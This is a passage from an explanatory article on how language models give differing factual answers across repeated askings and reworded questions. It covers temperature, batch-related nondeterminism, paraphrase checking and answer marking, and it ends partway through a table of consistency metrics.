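# Instability of language models' factual answers across rewording, repetition and time

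## What counts as an unstable factual answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, continue text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many people use these chatbots to look things up, but a model can answer the same question differently when someone repeats it, rewords it or asks it again weeks later. Answer instability means giving materially different answers to one factual question when the correct answer has not changed. The term applies to questions with a checkable answer, such as a date or a place of death, but not to opinions or creative writing, where the user may want variety.

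### Three ways of asking again

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They asked for a day and month, and only if the model knew them. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three are wrong. Even a reader who doesn't know the date can tell that at least two are wrong, since a person has only one birthday.

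A run is one asking of a question, and these three runs used the same wording. The researchers could instead have reworded the question ("On what day was Adam Kalai born?") or asked the original question again a month later. Repetition, rewording and delay are separate tests, and a model can pass one and fail another.

When the same question is repeated within a short time, any difference between the answers comes from randomness in how the model generates text or from small irregularities in the underlying computation. Rewording the question tests whether the answer also depends on the phrasing. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Anne Redpath, a Scottish painter who died in Edinburgh. A model completing a sentence about her gives Southampton after "expired at", London after "life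 ended in", and Edinburgh after "passed away in". A tester who tried only the last wording would have credited the model with the fact. A paraphrase set is a question together with rewordings that someone has checked for the same meaning.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Answers from different days may come from different models, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot and keep the product's name. Answers from the same model may also differ by chance, as Kalai's three birthdays did. A tester therefore needs to know how much answers vary within a day before interpreting a change between days.

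Psychologists have long had names for the first two tests. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between results when the same people take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to language models in a study of how they choose between gambles. There, test-retest reliability refers to variation across separate runs of one prompt (the text a user sends), and parallel-forms reliability refers to variation across versions of the prompt that differ in seemingly irrelevant details.

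The comparison with psychological testing is good but not perfect. A person may remember the first sitting of a test, whereas a model that starts a fresh conversation normally has no trace of the previous one, so repetition is a cleaner test for models than for people. It is still difficult to show that two versions of a question are equivalent, as it is with parallel forms of a psychological test. Psychologists would call a second sitting some months later a retest, but with chatbots it is better to treat the later date as a separate test, because the model may have changed in between.

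### How a model picks its words

A model normally builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than retrieving a finished answer and writing it out. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, called a logit (University of New Mexico explainer), for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure with the longer text, so an early choice affects everything after it.

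A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of token. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Anne Redpath died in" a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 50%, London 30% and Southampton 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software draws from these probabilities unchanged, and two runs produce the same city 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). At any other temperature *T* above zero, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 gives Edinburgh 65.8%, London 23.7% and Southampton 10.5%, and two runs agree half the time. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so every run produces Edinburgh.

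Setting the temperature to zero makes the answer repeatable, but it doesn't make the most probable answer more likely to be right. If the model had given London the 50%, it would have answered London every time. A temperature of zero also doesn't protect against rewording, because a new wording changes the probabilities. If "expired at" moved Southampton to 40% and Edinburgh to 35%, the model would always answer Southampton to that wording and Edinburgh to the other, so it would pass the repetition test but fail the rewording test.

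In ordinary use, language models rarely run at a temperature of zero. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values* (September 2025 version) states that Gemini models accept values from 0 to 2 and use 1 by default. It describes responses at zero as only "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible. Some current models may not let users set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that a request which sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can return an error. A tester of such a model has to measure the variation that users see.

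### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is how much a model's answers to the same question agree with each other, whether or not they are correct, while accuracy is how often they are correct. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, treated the two as separate objectives and measured each one. The answers below, to three wordings of each question, come from their tests of BERT-large, which Google released in 2018.

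| Question | Answers to the three wordings | Do they agree? | Are they correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Wales? | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Yes | Every time |
| Who developed Yahoo! Messenger? | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Yes | Never |
| Where was Adriaan Pauw born? | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | No | Once |
| Who developed iCloud? | Microsoft, Google, Sony | No | Never |

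The Yahoo! Messenger answer shows that consistency alone is not enough to judge a model. The answer is wrong in the same way each time, even though the question contains the name of the right company, and only a comparison with the correct answer reveals the error. Elazar and colleagues included an extreme case of this. For each type of fact, they scored a trivial rule that always gives the most common answer, whatever the subject (as if one were to answer "London" to every question about a birthplace). The rule was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. Psychologists would call it reliable but not valid.

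When a question has a single correct answer, any real disagreement among a model's answers shows that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement does not prove that the answers are correct, but it is weak evidence that they are. BERT-large gave matching answers to 65.2% of pairs of wordings for facts that it got right at least once, against 48.1% for facts that it never got right.

An accuracy score also doesn't measure consistency. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each of two runs, it may miss the same 20 questions both times, or it may miss an entirely different 20, in which case 40 questions have changed between right and wrong with no change in the score.

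### Differences that are not faults

Before counting a changed answer against a model, a tester has to rule out other explanations, the most obvious being that the fact itself has changed. If a government raises a benefit in April, a chatbot should give the old figure in March and the new one in May. A chatbot that gives the old figure both times is consistent but out of date. Full Fact scores this separately, under timeliness, and found cases of chatbots presenting old information as current or missing a change in a policy or figure. Any test that runs for weeks therefore needs a set of correct answers with dates attached.

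Some questions have more than one right answer. Hagström and colleagues found that the data behind an earlier test named both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console, so a model could give either name and match the data. They found similar duplicates in 280 of the 900 entries on official languages and dropped the whole category. Questions about neighbouring countries raise the same problem. When BERT-large completed three sentences about which country borders Albania, it answered Greece, Turkey and Kosovo, and both Greece and Kosovo are correct. Some of the questions in Full Fact's test concern rules that differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. If such a question doesn't specify the nation, it has several defensible short answers, and a good reply would point this out.

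A rewording may also change a question's meaning in a way that a careless check could miss, as when "Where did she die?" becomes "Where is she buried?" Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, call this "meaning drift" and object that earlier studies often generated paraphrases without strict checks, which left it unclear whether the model or the paraphrase had caused a change in the answer. They used software to compare each rewording with the original, then asked people to judge about 1,250 of the pairs. The annotators agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the set of questions, so a few apparent instabilities may still be due to the paraphrase.

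An answer that changes under clumsy wording is harder to classify. Few people would write that a painter "expired at" a city, though any reader would understand it. Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should give the same answer despite such mild variation, and on that view the answer "Southampton" counts as a fault. Someone choosing a product for ordinary users might reasonably give more weight to wordings those users would type.

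Finally, two answers may differ only in how they express the same thing. "Edinburgh" and "She died in Edinburgh" are one answer, and Faghih and colleagues count 0.25 and 1/4 as identical. Answers that differ in precision are harder to score. Elazar and colleagues state that a city and its country do not contradict each other as places of birth, but their scoring required an exact match, so Glasgow and Scotland, both on the list of permitted birthplaces, counted as different answers. Hagström and colleagues found overlapping options like these in 12 of the 30 types of fact they kept, so some of the reported inconsistency is an artefact of the scoring.

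Scoring can also hide instability. Faghih and colleagues grade each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model named Microsoft, Google and Sony in three separate answers about who developed iCloud, all three would be marked incorrect and the model would look stable, although a comparison of the names would find complete disagreement. Either method can suit a purpose, but their figures are not comparable.

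### ParaRel and the first measurements

The systematic study of rewording grew out of a debate about whether language models could replace databases of facts. A database returns the same entry however the user phrases the request. To test whether models do the same, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns covering 38 types of fact, such as who owns a company or which network first showed a television series. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both yield Showtime. Experts wrote and corrected the patterns, and graduate students confirmed 95.5% of a sample as paraphrases. The team calculated consistency scores using the 31 types of fact that allow only one answer.

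The models of the time, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, filled gaps in sentences rather than holding conversations. For each gap, the researchers took the highest-scoring name from a fixed list. This process involved no randomness, so any disagreement came from the wording. They then counted how many pairs of wordings produced the same name. For the best model, BERT-large, 61.1% of pairs did, with agreement ranging from 92% on capital cities to 44% on ownership. The model was accurate on 48.1% of facts with one standard wording, but on 29.5% when every wording had to produce the right answer. Even when wordings shared the same vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in such things as tense or word order, its answers matched 78.7% of the time.

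These figures have errors in both directions. The fixed list made the task easier, since the models could not answer with irrelevant words, while the duplicates and overlapping options made some sound answers look contradictory. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the finding. When Hagström and colleagues removed the duplicates, BERT-large scored 60%, and LLaMA-65B, a much larger model from 2023, scored 71%.

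*Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extends ParaRel to 45 other languages by machine translation, with human review for 11 of them, and reports that models were much less consistent in those languages than in English. Later work moved from filling in blanks to free-form question answering. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from 2025, on factual and mathematical questions with random sampling turned off. For the least stable combination of model and question set, 47% of the paraphrase sets still contained conflicting results.

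## Asking the same question again

Repetition is the simplest of the three tests, and it provides the baseline for the other two.

### Running a repeat test

1. Start a fresh conversation for every run. Earlier messages form part of the text that the model continues, so a second attempt in the same chat is a different input. In a chatbot that remembers past chats, log out or turn the memory off.
2. Send exactly the same input each time, including any standing instructions and the same choice about web search.
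3. Record the settings, the time and the snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model. If the product shows only a name, record the name and finish all the runs within minutes or hours, so that the company is unlikely to replace the model halfway through.
4. Decide on the number of runs in advance and keep every reply, including refusals and requests for clarification. Leave out only technical failures.
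5. Reduce each reply to the answer it contains, and compare the answers by meaning.

Chatbots almost never repeat themselves word for word. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by sending each request 50 times. Depending on the product, only 0.009% to 0.062% of pairs of replies to the same request had identical text. Comparing the text would have shown instability almost everywhere, even where the answers agreed, so the researchers had a language model extract the items each reply listed and merge different names for the same item. Two people checked 180 of the extracted lists and found no errors in the first items, and errors elsewhere in about 1% of the lists.

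Nicholson (2026) compared the text of replies in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly 99% of the replies from two small models were distinct, but the prompts included requests for gardening advice and a haiku about rain, for which the wording would be expected to vary. The score is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, so it cannot reach zero, and a model that produced the same text 20 times would score 0.05. At a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09, or about two different texts in 20 runs, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.24, or about five.

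The number of runs needed depends on how rare an answer the tester wants to detect. If a model gives a second answer with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten runs give an 89% chance of seeing an answer that comes up 20% of the time, but only a 40% chance of seeing one that comes up 5% of the time. With 50 runs, the chance of seeing the 5% answer rises to 92%.

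How hard it is to identify a model's most common answer depends on how close the runner-up is. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues looked at which item each chatbot most often put first in a list. When that item led the next by at least 40 percentage points, eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough 51% of the time and 25 runs only 60%. In such close cases, reporting how often each answer came up is more honest than naming a winner.

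Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked each multiple-choice question ten times and counted the model as consistent if at least nine answers matched. They meant this to be equivalent to giving the same answer 99% of the time. But by the binomial formula, a model that gives its most common answer only 80% of the time would still pass on 38% of such questions. The rule works well for comparing models over a thousand questions, but passing it is only weak evidence that a model answers any one of them consistently.

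### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

Some of the variation between identical runs comes from the deliberate randomness that the temperature setting controls. The rest is nondeterminism, which means different output from identical input and settings, and it can persist even at temperature zero. A tester who can set the temperature can separate the two by running the same questions at the default setting and again at zero, where any remaining variation is nondeterminism.

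The variation starts with rounding, because computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. This means that the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 twice, and the total is 1,230. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

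The lab argues that the operations that produce a language model's reply almost never depend on which core of a graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. It therefore rejects, for language models, the usual explanation for why the order would change, which is that a GPU's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication (the main operation in a model) 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical down to the last digit.

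The lab traced the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to keep the chip busy, and the software chooses its method of addition to suit the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up one complete sum. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, hand the pieces to different cores and then combine the subtotals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which changes the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user can't see or control.

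A change in a distant decimal place usually leaves the same token most likely. But when two tokens are almost tied, the change can swap their order. The model then continues a different text, and the two replies can drift further apart with every token.

To see how often this happens, the lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download and run. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

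The first split was between two correct answers, since Queens is part of New York City. The lab counted distinct texts, so its 80 versions are not necessarily 80 different factual accounts of Feynman's life. The test shows that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical text, but not how often the facts change. Short tests can also miss rare errors. If "New York City" had been wrong, ten runs would have had about an 8% chance of revealing it.

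The lab fixed the order of addition so that it didn't depend on the size of the batch, which engineers call batch-invariant computation. It had to rewrite three operations: matrix multiplication, a step that rescales the numbers, and attention, in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention was the hardest to rewrite. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number of pieces at another, depending on the load. The lab fixed the size of the pieces, so that 1,000 entries always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. After all three changes, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

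Batch-invariant software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The lab had put little effort into optimisation, so these times could be shortened. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running open models, adopted the method that same month. People who run their own models can therefore switch it on, while users of a commercial service have to rely on the provider. Even with the method on, a different chip or software version may still change the output.

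### Where the model is undecided

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the token probabilities behind the text. They took questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and ran each one 50 times in batches with other randomly chosen questions. They used open models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), four types of chip, and batches of 2 to 16 questions. If the computation were perfectly repeatable, each probability would have been the same in all 50 runs.

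The probability moved by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the leading candidate tokens, but most of these had almost no chance of being selected. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and substantial for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size but differed little across chips, models and model sizes.

The formula that turns logits, the model's raw scores, into probabilities explains the pattern. The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or not. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is its lead over the second in logits. If rounding raises *d* by 0.1, for example, a token at 50% moves to 52.5%, while a token at 99% moves only to 99.1%. At a temperature of zero, this shift can change which token is chosen when the two are nearly tied, but not when one is at 99%.

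Nondeterminism therefore changes the output where the model gives nearly equal probability to different continuations. These may state different facts or only phrase the same fact differently, as with Queens and New York City. This is another reason to compare answers by meaning.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that nondeterminism will noticeably affect text at temperatures above zero. This seems overstated for a repeat test. If two answers each have a probability of 50%, ordinary sampling makes two runs disagree half the time. Raising the first answer's probability to 52.5% lowers the disagreement rate to 49.9%, a change no practical test would detect.

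Short answers are less likely to change between runs, because they contain fewer tokens at which the text can diverge. If one token in 1,000 flipped because two candidates were nearly tied (an invented rate), a ten-token answer would change in 1% of runs and a 1,000-token answer in 63%. This matters for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that small rounding differences early in that working can lead to different reasoning and eventually affect accuracy. Batch size, the number of chips and the chip version all changed responses at a temperature of zero, so anyone testing a model on their own machines should record the hardware too.

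### What users can still control

Most testers use a model through a company's service, and several current models no longer accept a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from a request unless they have set "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they never accept a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a tester who uses it is measuring the model without its reasoning, which may not be the version that customers see. The same rule applies to token probabilities, so a tester of a reasoning model cannot look for near-ties as Fu and colleagues did.

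Like Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 can reject a request that sets the temperature. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to many companies' models, documents an error for any non-default value, which at least alerts the tester. The *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to models, warns that the temperature is ignored in Claude Opus 4.7 requests sent through it. Those requests still succeed, so the tester may record a temperature of zero for runs that never used it.

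Comparisons between models can be uneven when one doesn't accept the same temperature setting as the others. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on removing identifying details from medical records. They ran seven at a temperature of zero, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept the setting through Amazon's service. They disclosed this exception, and other testers should do the same. Testers can check whether a model supports a setting in the provider's own documentation for that exact model, since intermediaries may handle the setting differently. They can also send the same open-ended request ten times at zero and ten times at the highest permitted temperature. If the replies vary as much at zero, the setting is probably doing nothing.

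Some services offer a seed, a starting number that fixes the series of random draws. In principle, the same seed makes sampled answers repeatable without lowering the temperature, but it removes only the deliberate randomness, and providers promise little. OpenAI describes its seed as a "best effort" and expects outputs to be "mostly" identical if the seed, the settings and the "system fingerprint" all match. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the combination of model, infrastructure and configuration behind a reply. It is worth recording with every run because it may change a few times a year as OpenAI updates its servers. Microsoft gives a similar warning and adds that allowing longer replies generally makes them less repeatable, presumably because each extra token is another chance to diverge. LangChain, which makes tools for building on language models, also describes the seed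 for Google's models as a best effort, with a random one by default.

OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. A user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed and that the older Chat Completions interface marks it as deprecated. A forum post is weak evidence, so a tester who needs a seed should check the current reference pages first. The public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity do not let users set a temperature, so testers there can only repeat the question and count the answers.

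### What repeated runs have found

*Ask Again* is the largest of these repeat studies. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent 200 prompts in English or German to the three websites without logging in, with the location set to Germany or the United States. They ran each of the 1,200 combinations of prompt, website and country 50 times between 11 and 14 July 2026. Two replies to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. On average, two lists shared 60% of the items that appeared in either. The first item never changed in 315 of the 1,200 combinations, and the whole list never changed in 65.

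| Product | Pairs of replies with the same first item | Combinations in which the first item changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 81% |

Chatbots probably contradict themselves less than 32% of the time on questions with one correct answer, though the study's data can't show how much less. Every prompt called for a list. The researchers rejected questions with a single answer, such as who carried the American flag at the 2014 Olympics, and kept some subjective ones, including a request for quirky sites from the early web. If one reply about the main crops of the United States begins with maize and the next with soybeans, both may be correct. In 41% of the pairs with different first items, each list contained the other's first item further down. Replies to objective prompts were also more consistent than replies to subjective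 ones, scoring about 0.2 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement between ranked lists, after adjustment for other features.

The researchers could rule out changes to the products during the test as an explanation. For each product, the runs of a typical combination spanned less than seven minutes, and replies further apart in time were no less alike. Web search explains only part of the variation. When two ChatGPT replies used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists scored 0.82 for agreement, compared with 0.73 for ChatGPT replies in general. The remaining difference could come from sampling, nondeterminism, material that the model read but did not cite, or experiments by the provider, which an outsider cannot tell apart.

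Differences between prompts accounted for 69% of the variation in stability, and differences between the three products for about 1%. Answers were more stable for prompts the researchers wrote themselves than for prompts taken from existing collections, including real users' chats. A tester who makes up tidy questions may therefore overestimate how stable a product's answers are.

Repeating a question on one product is also a poor guide to how another will answer. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their replies. Perplexity never mentioned it and listed the same three other sports in all 100 of its replies.

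Multiple-choice tests remove most of the ambiguity, because each answer is a single letter and only one is correct. Pinhanez and colleagues, at IBM, ran such tests on 26 open models at three temperatures. The results below are for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. "Consistent" means that at least nine out of ten answers matched.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Share of those answered correctly |
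|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% |

Raising the temperature lowered the small Llama model's accuracy by only three points but made its answers inconsistent on half the questions. This inconsistency would not have been visible in its overall score, which varied by only a few tenths of a point between passes through the test. The larger models were much more consistent. The researchers acknowledge that memorization may explain some of this, because larger models train on more text and are more likely to have seen the test questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current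 products.

Many of the consistent answers were wrong. Mixtral 8x7B, another of the larger models, answered 99% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, but 29% of all its answers were consistently wrong. On MedQA, a set of American medical licensing exam questions, the small model BioMistral-7B did worse despite its training on medical text. It answered 75% of the questions consistently and got about two thirds of those wrong.

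## Rewording questions and scoring the answers

A rewording test has one more step than a repeat test, because the tester has to show that all the wordings of a question mean the same thing. Scoring is also harder, since the phrasing of an answer tends to change with the phrasing of the question. A mistake in either step can look like instability in the model.

### Building a paraphrase set

Faghih and colleagues carried out all four stages of rewording questions: they generated rewordings, discarded near-copies, checked that each rewording asked for exactly the same thing as the original, and had people audit a sample.

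They had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, write the rewordings. For variety, they gave it different hints, such as reordering the clauses, using safe synonyms or adopting a casual tone, but forbade any change of meaning. They kept only rewordings with a word overlap below 0.8, where word overlap is the number of words two versions share divided by the number of words in the shorter one.

Each remaining candidate had to pass two checks. GPT-4.1-mini was asked whether the two versions had the same meaning and answered yes or no, and a smaller model tested for entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing only one direction would miss a lost detail. For example, anyone who knows the date of Anne Redpath's death also knows the year, but someone who knows the year may not know the date, so asking for the year is not equivalent to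 asking for the date.

Finally, five people audited the sample of about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the software on 97% and 98% of pairs in the two sets of factual questions, but on only 92% of pairs of school mathematics problems, perhaps because these contain more details that rewording can lose.

The invented rewordings below, all of "Where did Anne Redpath die?", show what each stage should catch.

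| Rewording | Word overlap | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Anne Redpath pass away? | 0.8 | Discard as a near-copy |
| Can you tell me what place Anne Redpath passed away in? | 0.4 | Keep |
| Where is Anne Redpath buried? | 0.6 | Discard: it asks for a different place |
| Was it in Edinburgh that Anne Redpath passed away? | 0.4 | Discard: it contains the answer |
| In which city did Anne Redpath pass away? | 0.6 | Ask a person: "Scotland" answers the original but not this |

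The overlap rule can reject natural rewordings of short questions, such as "Where did Anne Redpath pass away?" Small changes like this one altered BERT-large's answers in the ParaRel tests, so a tester with short questions should raise the limit or deliberately add some one-word changes. Choi (2025) avoided the problem in *RoParQ* by dropping questions of fewer than ten words, reasoning that they are hard to reword without changing the meaning.

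Faghih and colleagues used the same model to write the rewordings and to judge them, so it could have missed its own errors. To test this, they added GPT-5 as a second judge for the school mathematics problems and kept only the rewordings that both models accepted. Agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The researchers report that their conclusions did not change, and the figures for weaker models barely moved. For Llama 3 8B, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result on 13.7% of questions before the stricter check and 13.1% after it. But the figure fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty rewordings may therefore account for a large share of the instability measured in stable models.

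### How a faulty rewording creates false instability

Campese and Lauriola's *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering* contains an example of a rewording that changes the question, though the paper doesn't present this as a fault. The original question was "What month and year was 'Welcome to Paradise' first released?", and the expected answer was December 1991. A model turned this into the search query "'Welcome to Paradise' release date", which no longer asks for the first release. A song can be released more than once, so the two questions can have different answers. The largest model in the comparison answered October 1994 and got no credit. If it had answered the original question correctly, a tester would have recorded a change from right to wrong, even though the model may have answered a different question.

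Campese and Lauriola checked 150 English and 150 Italian rewordings by hand and judged about 5% of them not equivalent to the original. Automatic checks in six languages revealed three recurring errors. Some translations used the wrong sense of a word, so that the course of a river became an academic course in Chinese. Some rewordings dropped details from long questions. Others contained the answer, which makes the question easier and can hide a model's failures.

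Even a low rate of faulty rewordings can affect many sets. If 5% of rewordings are faulty, independently of each other, 37% of sets with nine rewordings contain at least one faulty version (1 − 0.95⁹). Many of these faults will not change the answer, but a tester should read the sets with conflicting results before attributing the conflict to the model. The audit also needs to be large enough to estimate the fault rate precisely. If people find that 5% of 150 rewordings are faulty, the true rate could be from about 2.5% to 10%.

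### Marking free-text answers

The simplest way to mark a reply is to check whether it exactly matches one of a list of accepted answers. This gives the same mark every time but rejects many correct replies. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact matching with human judgments of 141 replies to general-knowledge questions. Exact matching accepted none of the 26 wrong replies, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones. Accepting any reply that contained a listed answer reduced the wrongful rejections to 19 but let two wrong replies through.

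Strict marking makes a model's answers look unstable when rewording a question changes only the form of the reply. If a terse question yields "Edinburgh" and a chatty one yields "She died in Edinburgh, Scotland", exact matching marks only the first as correct.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, show how large such an effect can be. They gave models the same questions with 12 versions of the instructions. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the answers with a common shortcut, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores what it would write. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When they instead had another model compare the written replies with the correct answers, the standard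 deviation fell to half a percentage point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are marked. Their results are strong evidence against the shortcut, but they don't show that rewording a question is harmless, because the 12 versions changed the instructions and answer format but not the question itself. Some variation also remained with better marking. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 very hard science questions, they found both right and wrong answers to 24 of them.

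Many recent studies use a model as the judge. It receives the question, the accepted answer and the reply, and labels the reply, for example as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) describes a hand check in which a judge labelled 92% of short answers correctly. If such errors were independent, a model that answered a question correctly five times would have all five answers marked correct only 66% of the time (0.92⁵), and about a third of these stable questions would look unstable. The real effect is probably smaller, since a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies.

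However, *JudgeSense* (2026) warns that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. To find replies that cause this, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, had a judge mark each reply ten times. They set its temperature to 2, which makes verdicts vary more than usual but helps find borderline cases. One question asked how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The listed answer was 200, and a model said 180. The judge's instructions had required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, so the researchers replaced this rule with an explicit range of accepted answers for each numerical question, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe.

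The judge was also inconsistent when a correct reply added information or when a reply hedged. Hedging makes it harder to tell "incorrect" from "not attempted", and a score based on three labels counts any move between them as a change. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test, reports that its judge agreed with experts on this distinction only 75% of the time for one model's replies. Agreement rose to 98% after examples of common mistakes were added to the judge's instructions.

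Using several judges reduces the effect of one judge's quirks. Faghih and colleagues used four and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both of the OpenAI judges. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used the majority verdict of three judges from different companies. During development, its researchers noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. Extra judges help little with such a gap if they all use the same list. Feng and colleagues found that judges with access to retrieved facts were much better at recognising correct answers that were not listed.

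Leaving out the replies that a judge can't decide on can skew the score. In tests of four earlier graders, Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of the replies labelled "cannot judge" were correct.

A simple safeguard is to group the replies that give the same answer, mark each distinct answer once, and apply that mark to the whole group. Random errors by the judge then can't make identical answers look unstable, although one mistake will affect every reply in the group. The tester should also have the judge mark a sample of replies twice, to measure how much its marks vary, and check by hand the sets with conflicting marks.

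### Accuracy over several askings

Suppose a tester asks a model four questions, five times each, and the model answers them correctly 5, 4, 2 and 0 times. The tester can repeat one wording five times or use five wordings from a paraphrase set. For each question, *n* is the number of times it is asked, *c* is the number of correct answers, and *p* is *c*/*n*.

| Question | Correct answers | *p* | Pairwise agreement | (2*p* − 1)² | pass@2 | pass^2 |
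|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 55% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 67.5% | 42.5% |

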